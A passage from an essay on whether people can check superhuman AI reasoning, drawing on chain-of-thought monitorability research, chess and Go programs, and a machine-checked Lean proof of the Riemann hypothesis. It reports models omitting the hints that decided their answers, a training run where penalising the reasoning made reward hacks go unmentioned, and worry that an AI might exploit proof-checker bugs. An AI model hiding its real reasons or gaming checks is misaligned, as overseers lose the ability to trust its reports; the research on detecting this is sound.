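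R1's scores in the two studies differ by 20 points, so the score depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. The model may mention a misleading hint in order to argue against it, whereas a helpful hint agrees with the puzzle's logic, so the model can reason its way to the answer without it.

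*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on ordinary questions, without the planted hints that real questions lack, by asking contradictory versions of each. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving sensible-looking reasons both times. Those reasons can't have decided both answers. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful. Like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, they sometimes gave plausible reasons that couldn't account for their choices.

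Failing to mention a hint is the same kind of omission as the hidden use of nationality in the MONA loan experiment. Every line of the reasoning may be true and relevant, yet the reasoning may still leave out the factor that decided the answer. The hospital director has to weigh considerations against each other, so she needs to know about all the important ones.

These failures may not be limited to easy questions, where the model has settled on an answer before it writes anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests this by interfering with the written reasoning of four open models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The researchers found failures at all three levels of necessity they studied. A model may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced it.

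Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten the reasoning, since every word takes computing time. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines the effects of training models to reason more briefly. Across seven kinds of task, the reasoning mostly became less useful for predicting the model's answers to related questions. It still mostly revealed when a planted influence had affected the answer. So even if a model's reasoning reveals biases at about the same rate, it can become a poorer guide to what the model would do in other circumstances, which is what the hospital director wants to know when she asks what would happen if influenza arrived late.

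### Harder problems with nothing written down

Models also need the written steps less than they did. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and their co-authors measured what 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), could do when they had to answer at once. They used 43 sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, and estimated how long each question takes a person with pencil, paper and a calculator. For each model, they fitted a curve that amounts to

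chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time, k controls how quickly success falls off as questions get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If k is 1, the chance is one in four for a question three times as long as the horizon.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Some correct answers may come from memory rather than reasoning, and another AI model estimated the human times for some question sets. Answering at once is also unnatural for reasoning models, so the results may understate what they can do.

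Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. They wrote the report for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests models before their release. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes (both figures are from a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

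The institute's times in minutes can't be compared with those of Ward and colleagues, because the institute used only mathematics problems and based its times on how long strong students took to solve them. But on the institute's own scale, the jump is nearly sevenfold, which would have taken almost three years at one doubling a year.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the change. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at the company found that models reason better without written steps when their basic training has made them better at predicting text. Researchers measure that skill by perplexity:

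perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how unsure a model is, on average, about each word (strictly, each word fragment) in a text before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Much of what developers try to do when they train a bigger model is lower its perplexity, so ordinary progress also brings better silent reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

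Some design changes can make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing a word. Looping lengthens the path of computation that Redwood Research wants companies to measure, without adding anything a person can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called visible reasoning an opportunity. By September 2026, he was warning against a race toward systems whose reasoning people can't monitor, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

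All this makes the models look more like the Dreyfus brothers' experts, who see at a glance what a competent person has to work out. It removes one reason for doubting premise 3, since models no longer have to reason in words to do hard tasks. But it doesn't establish the premise, because a model that finds an answer without writing out its reasoning can still write a justification afterwards for an overseer to check. The overseer loses a record of how the model reached the answer, but that record was already incomplete.

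Silent reasoning has not replaced written reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of about a year with about six months for software tasks in which models may write as much as they like. They attribute most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 to written reasoning. A year-long hospital plan would surely take a person much longer than 40 minutes, so a system drawing one up would probably still have to write out a good deal of its reasoning.

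### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Written reasoning also depends on what training rewards. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought as well as to its work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

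As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, 11 of them silently, and that the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, to 126. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while acknowledged hacks would have fallen slightly, from 89 to about 80.

This was one small run that was not used in any product. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, hacking-related words stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

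Approving plans based on the system's explanations could create the same pressure, even if no one makes a mistake. If an overseer rejects plans whose reasons sound bad, and developers train the system on her decisions, they reward reasons that sound good. It may be safest to keep the working notes out of the training signal and have the system write a separate justification for her to check.

### Training models to explain themselves

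Training can also make the written reasoning more useful. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, observe that a chain of thought can look like a complete account of a model's computation, but that its contents depend on the pressures that shaped it. They add a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. Their measure is mutual information, which for a question X, reasoning C and answer Y is the average value of

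log [ p(Y | X, C) / p(Y | X) ]

The numerator is the answer's probability once someone has seen the reasoning, and the denominator is its probability from the question alone. Reasoning that doesn't change the probability scores log 1, which is zero. Reasoning that raises it from 20 to 80 per cent scores log 4, or about 1.4.

Bakker and Anwar report in their summary that this restored much of what had been lost in three sets of models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing, for example by compressing it. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning of models they had not degraded. The measure alone would give a high score to reasoning that simply announced the answer, so it strengthens the link between the reasoning and the answer but does not guarantee that the reasoning states what caused the answer.

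In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues studied whether a model can learn to report what causes its answers. They first used other methods to find out what was happening inside a model, such as which words in a question had influenced its answer. Then they trained the model to describe this in plain language. After tens of thousands of examples, it could do so with some success on new cases. A model generally explained itself better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack.

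Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested judgements closer to those an overseer cares about. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays by giving each attribute a weight. A flat's natural light, for example, might count for twice as much as its quiet surroundings. The researchers picked the weights at random and showed the model only examples of choices, so it could not have found the weights in anything people had written. It still reported them fairly accurately, and training it to report them better on some decisions also improved its reports on others. GPT-4o could therefore partly state the formula behind its own judgements, whereas Goldberg had to fit one to his clinicians' judgements from outside.

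In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, the first author of the addition study, recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to a model's internal activity while asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the addition and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and the strongest models almost never reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing. In some cases the model mentioned the thought before the concept could have affected anything it had written, so it could not have inferred the addition from its own text.

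Twenty per cent is far too low for an overseer to rely on. But these experiments do show that a model's account of itself doesn't always come from human explanations, as the account of carrying did. They also give developers a way to train models to give better accounts, provided someone can find out the truth independently.

### Reading the network from outside

Independent evidence has to come from people and programs that study the network itself. Researchers have generally thought that the network's smallest parts, its neurons, often mix several unrelated concepts, so Lindsey and colleagues built features to use in place of neurons. These features may work differently from the neurons they replace, so investigators have to test their findings on the real network.

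The length limit also applies here because a network has so many parts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 460,000 neurons of the relevant kind. Studying each for a minute would take a person more than four working years. Even if every neuron turned out to have one clear job, she still would not know how they combine to produce a plan. AI tools can do much of the labelling, but an explanation that only another machine could use would not help the director.

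Examining a network from outside may matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. Some experimental systems replace most of the written reasoning with a few lists of numbers that nobody can read. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared ways of detecting whether such systems had relied on a hint. One method trains a simple detector, called a probe, on the network's internal activity, and another translates the numbers into text. In their tests on mathematics and question answering, success depended more on the task and on how much access the investigators had to the network than on whether the model reasoned in words. Detecting a hint that one already suspects is a narrow task, but the tests showed that investigators could sometimes identify what had influenced an answer without written reasoning.

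The biggest difference from the human case is that engineers can copy an AI system, change one thing in its records and run it again from exactly the same starting point, as often as they like. They can also switch off a part of the network in one copy and leave it on in another. The nurse who was worried by a baby's colour can't go back and see that baby without the mottled skin, and if an interviewer asks her twice, she remembers the first time. The hint studies already rely on rerunning the model, because the researchers could tell that a cue mattered only by running the model with and without it.

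So a system's failure to report its own reasons is weak evidence for premise 3. Researchers worked out the method of addition that Claude could not describe, and others have extracted concepts from a chess program and taught them to grandmasters. But researchers have mostly explained single answers, or tested for influences they had thought of in advance. Nobody has explained anything as large as the hospital's plan in this way.

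The director could still learn something about why the system chose March. Her engineers could take a copy of the system, remove the records of patients who stayed on in spring because they had no care at home, and see whether it still chose to close the ward that month. If the forecast rests on 40,000 small regularities, removing each one separately would take 40,000 runs. Many may matter only in combination, and testing every pair would take about 800 million runs. But if removing those patients' records moves the closure to another month, the director has a reason she can check on the ward.

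## Learning from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go players have long tried to find out what AI systems know by studying the moves of programs that beat them, rather than by taking a network apart. They have more experience of learning from superhuman players than anyone else. They also know that the programs are better, because they keep losing to them, whereas the hospital director has no such proof about her system's plan for the year.

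### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame database lists every possible arrangement of a few chess pieces, with the result of perfect play and the number of moves it takes. A program builds it backwards from the checkmates. Let d be the number of moves left, counting both players' moves. For any position in which one side can force a win,

d = 1 + the smallest d the winner can move to, on the winner's turn

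d = 1 + the largest d the loser can move to, on the loser's turn

A beginner who knows how the pieces move could check any entry against the entries one move later. The database is also a faithful explanation of how the program plays, since the program just looks up the best move. But it explains a move only by showing that the others take longer to win or don't win at all.

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built one of the first endgame databases, for king and queen against king and rook. Strong players considered this an easy win for the side with the queen. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, a US champion, played the queen's side against Thompson's program from a position where perfect play wins in 31 moves. He failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow, partly because the program defended in ways no master would have expected. Browne studied the ending for a couple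 of weeks, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had improved a good deal, although the program never explained its moves.

Two bishops against a knight proved much harder. Since 1851, textbooks had treated one defensive set-up near the corner as a draw. Thompson's database showed in 1983 that the bishops win from almost everywhere, though it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British endgame authority, studied the ending using the database, alongside the computer scientists Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko. Michie and Bratko (1987) used it to develop ideas about turning a database into knowledge people can use. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, turned to programs that form new concepts from examples. As far as anyone has shown, none of this produced a short set of principles to guide a player through the whole win.

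The grandmaster John Nunn made more progress with endings of this kind. Between 1992 and 1995, he published three books that analyse more than twenty of them using Thompson's databases, and he expected people to keep finding explanations that are easier to understand. Such progress is what we would expect if the limit is practical. Even if part of the bishops' win can never be explained by principles, this wouldn't be a case of the strong limit, because the database is itself a finite set of checkable steps, though there are many millions of them.

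Michie thought a program's knowledge should fit what a person can hold in mind. A database needs almost no calculation but far more memory than anyone has, while a program that searches ahead needs little memory but may examine millions of positions, which no person can do. Michie called the range in between the "human window", where someone remembers a manageable number of patterns and does a manageable amount of calculation. *Automating the synthesis of expert knowledge* (Michie, 1984) describes ways of generating programs that both a human brain and a machine can analyse and run. In one method from this period, an expert divides a problem into small questions, and a computer learns a short set of rules for each from examples.

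An overseer has to check one plan, not run a program in her head, and she can use paper and assistants, so she might be able to approve a plan that falls outside Michie's window. His strictest standard for machine learning, which he proposed in 1988, is closer to her problem. It requires a program to teach people what it has learned, and those people must then do better than if they had studied the same examples on their own.

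### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search uses these suggestions to explore what might happen next. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity, so people already had names for some of what AlphaZero had learned.

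Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't yet have. They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, which picks out a pattern in the network's activity. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a clearly worse line that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same point in the rejected line. They look for a v such that

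v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. The chosen line therefore has at least as much of the concept as the alternative at every step. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method favours lists that are mostly zeros, so that each concept contains little that is irrelevant. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

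Many of the concepts found this way were already known or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI system, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

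The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. For each set, they worked out the main patterns from which the rest could be built up. Then they calculated

novelty = error in rebuilding v from k human-game patterns − error in rebuilding v from k AlphaZero-game patterns

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both filters.

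Novelty in this sense depends on which positions occur in human games, not directly on what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea she seldom gets the chance to play, so a concept could pass this filter without being new to her.

In one of the researchers' examples, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to start transferring its pieces to the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and they describe this one roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They also drew graphs linking the new concepts to familiar ones, such as controlling more space. These descriptions give players some idea of what the concepts involve, but not enough to choose or check a move.

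### What four grandmasters learned

The researchers therefore taught the concepts by example. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, describes how they taught four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first chose a move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred line and some of the alternatives it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that exemplified the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

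All four did better the second time. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct moves:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they improved from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. That is a large improvement for players already among the best in the world, but one player accounted for five of the eleven extra moves, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one.

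The study had no comparison group. The researchers had checked that the AI pupil learned more from a concept's own positions than from random ones, but they did not check this for the grandmasters. So the players may have learned something more general, for instance that AlphaZero often prefers a slow, quiet move to a direct attack, which would raise their scores on any set of AlphaZero's positions. The second set may also have been easier, as the researchers acknowledge. And since no grandmaster studied the positions without AlphaZero's lines, the results can't show whether the method meets Michie's strictest standard. In the abstract of the published version, Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept.

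Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero also causes problems. In one drawn position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that immediately forced a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". The grandmaster was surely right about games against people. The researchers also noticed that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else, which counted as a mistake.

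A blog post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts in the first place. It discusses a position where the natural move was to put a bishop on a good square directly. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Provoking a weakness is an old idea. It was so strong here because White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which leaves White better if the pawn has moved but lost if it hasn't. A player could know the idea well and still miss the move because she hadn't calculated that far. The objection seems right for this position, though it doesn't explain why the players improved on new ones.

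After seeing AlphaZero's line in that position, the grandmaster explained in a few sentences what was wrong with the natural move. It let Black advance another pawn and reach a good position, whereas AlphaZero's line provoked a pawn move that made this advance weaker and gave White's pawns something to attack. AlphaZero had supplied only the moves, so these reasons, which another strong player can check, came from the grandmaster.

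This didn't always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position from another concept, which involved giving up material for more space. In a later position from the same concept, he or she considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that some concepts need more examples or are inherently hard for people. A stated principle might have helped, but nobody had one.

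### Calculation inside apparent intuition

People may fail to put a program's skill into words partly because their own concepts don't fit it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It produces a move directly from the position, much as the Dreyfus brothers thought a master does. In the network's early layers, simple detectors could identify whether a position had a given concept with up to about 85 per cent accuracy. By the fifteenth of its 18 layers, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

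Lomasov and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the network's thinking becomes alien as it gets closer to a move. The last layers have to produce a move, but they don't have to preserve a readable record of the steps that led to it, so those steps may be unreadable there because the network has discarded them.

Their other finding is more worrying for an overseer. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless, but controlling the centre still matters. The network's rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess but drops close to amateur level in Chess960. The detectors also did worse on Chess960 positions. For knights on strong outposts, their accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent. Much of the network's skill seems to depend on familiar positions, and someone who had seen it play only ordinary chess would not know how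 badly it could play in unfamiliar ones.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's design. They turned off the program's search, so the network had to choose a move from a single evaluation of the position. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple detector trained on the network's internal activity identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the activity at particular squares with activity from a slightly different position. Changing it at the square where a later move would land disrupted the network's choice far more than changing it at most other squares, which shows that the network was using information about the later move to choose the present one.

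Diogo Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found signs that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the current position.

These results weaken the argument from apparent intuition to premise 3, the claim that nobody can put superhuman AI competence into checkable steps. A network that outputs a move at once may still have computed that giving up a knight forces the opponent to capture it and then leads to checkmate, which anyone can check on a board. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions that a short series of forced moves settles. No such series explains AlphaZero's decision to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, and no one has found a similarly clear reason inside a network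 for a plan whose benefits come slowly.

### Go after move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had learned that this gives the opponent too much territory. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) writes that the commentators almost unanimously thought no human would play it. AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He later said he had thought the program was only calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

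The engineers' figure accurately describes the program but doesn't explain why the move was good. Dean agrees with one of the engineers that AlphaGo was in a sense a very simple program. People can understand how a program learns and searches without understanding a particular move it makes. Hassabis (2026) treats move 37 in *From games to biology and beyond* as a sign that these methods were ready for scientific problems, where people would presumably also want explanations.

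For more than a year after the match, players could study the games DeepMind released but couldn't query AlphaGo themselves. Then free programs such as Leela Zero appeared. They show the estimated chance of winning for each likely move and the continuation the program predicts. A player can also try her own move and see the program's reply.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It found that the moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived, and that players also tried more new ones. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, interprets the same data as showing that the programs had very little effect on human performance.

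It is hard to tell whether professionals understand the program's moves or have only memorised them, because a program graded their play. A player who memorises the program's opening moves will score higher whether or not she understands them. Professionals improved most in the opening, where memorising is easiest, which gives some support to the view that they memorised. Still, a good opening move helps to win the game even if the player learned it by heart.

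According to the essayist Karlsson's summary of earlier research by Shin, Kim and Kim, they argue that Leela Zero helped players because, unlike AlphaGo, it showed the reasoning behind its moves. If so, people need to see some of a superhuman player's analysis, not just its moves. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't distinguish the effect of seeing the analysis from the effect of having the program. Leela Zero also let players ask as many questions as they liked, and by then they had had more time to absorb AlphaGo's style.

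The word "reasoning" also overstates what Leela Zero displays, which is an estimated chance of winning, such as 54 per cent, and the continuation it expects. These give players quick, clear feedback on every move, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning a reliable intuition. So Go players may have gained mainly better intuition. Some do look for reasons, though. A strong amateur commenting on Karlsson's site describes how the professional Michael Redmond works through a program's variations at length and relates them to similar positions he has known.

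By 2026, the programs had changed how professionals train. Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, published in MIT Technology Review that February, reports that even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves. In a passage quoted by Laight (2026), one professional says a program seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and describes learning from it as less a matter of rational thought. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), which carries text from the same report, players now try to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when the thinking behind them remains mysterious. The former world champion Ke Jie compares training to preparing for an exam by memorising model answers, in South China Morning Post's *Can’t beat the machine?*

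羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5 per cent of his moves match a program's recommendation, against an average of 28.5 per cent. In July 2026, he played three games against KataGo, a leading free program, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first game and said afterwards that KataGo's unexpected opening had made all his preparation useless within two moves. He then won the other two, the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. Two stones is a substantial advantage between strong players, so the best human was still well behind the program after ten years of study.

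### What examples give an overseer

The Go players and grandmasters learned to agree with a program more often. In these games that usually means judging better, because thousands of results have shown the program's strength. But players who learn to agree with a program can also learn its mistakes. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a version of KataGo in 14 out of 15 games. He used a plan that researchers had found by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large ring of KataGo's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. A player who had just absorbed KataGo's judgement of such positions would have been wrong about them too. People could state this weakness in a sentence and check it on a board, which was better than having only examples to learn from.

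The hospital director could also learn from examples. Suppose her system shows her the records of forty past years at other hospitals, with the plan it would have recommended for each. She might begin to recognise the kind of year when closing a ward in spring makes sense. She would probably notice sooner when a later plan looked odd, and she might ask better questions about it. But if the board asked her why the ward should close this March, she could say only that it looked like the right sort of year, just as the Dreyfus brothers' ballistics expert was certain about a bullet but couldn't say why.

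She would also have learned from the system she is supposed to check. If it has consistently underestimated infections on crowded wards, she will learn to do the same from forty of its plans. She could guard against this by studying what actually happened in those years. She could also judge each year before seeing the system's plan, as the grandmasters did in their first round, so that she at least knows where she and the system disagree.

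Examples may still lead the director to reasons she can check. The grandmaster who saw AlphaZero provoke the pawn move could explain afterwards why it worked. Similarly, the director might notice that most of the hospitals where a spring closure succeeded had the same shortage of care at home, and she could then check whether her own hospital has it. But she or someone else would have to find that reason first, and they might not find it before March.

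## Proofs that are checked but not understood

The grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero more often, although nobody could write down the principles behind its moves for others to check. In November 2026, by contrast, mathematicians received an argument that none of them understood, although a computer could check every step.

The argument proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros are complex numbers with real part ½, which would tightly limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and came without a paper. *A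 claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Experts normally take months to check a major proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A few days later, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

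### How a proof checker works

A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that someone has checked all the way down to the basic rules of logic. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, and each must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier entries, one of the form "A" and the other of the form "if A, then this". Lean's logic is different, but the principle is the same. For example, suppose that 2 means 1 + 1, 3 means 2 + 1 and 4 means 3 + 1, and that one rule allows a + (b + 1) to become (a + b) + 1. Then

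2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

Each step replaces a symbol with its definition or applies the rule. A computer, or a person who has never counted anything, can confirm every step by comparing patterns.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. If the kernel had a bug, it might accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner describes how AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and how people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof they had asked for. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unprompted, but he built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

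The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, on Alpöge's proof. One of them, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). This took about 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A person who spent a minute on each item would need about twelve working years.

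So the length limit did not stop the checkers, though it would have stopped any human reader. People have to trust the checkers, but not Claude. Claude did not write all of the checkers, and a mistake would have to get past every one of them.

### What someone still has to read

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone has to read that statement to find out whether it means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because the checker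 would accept a proof of it and people would wrongly think they had proved the intended theorem.

Readers had to read very little of the Riemann hypothesis proof to see what it claimed. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, identifies two of the 175,187 files as the whole claim. One states the generalised results, and the other proves everything by citing the remaining files. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the original hypothesis before Alpöge had a proof, and two programs confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

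Other theorems need much more reading. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code attached, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

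A readable paper can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. According to Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Someone who followed the paper and trusted it because of the check would be relying on a check of a different argument. An overseer could make the same mistake if a system gave her a clear explanation of its plan and a certificate for something else.

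### Whether a readable account exists

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. They also posted an edition meant for reading, which is about 300,000 lines long. That the reading edition is about four times as long suggests that a shorter proof is not necessarily easier to follow.

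Several people have written accounts in ordinary mathematical prose, all of them partial. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page draft that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims without proving any of them outright. He followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who states exactly which steps are taken on trust.

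The overall route is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into three parts. The hard part shows that certain sums over the prime numbers satisfy

sum up to x ≤ x^(½ + 9ε)

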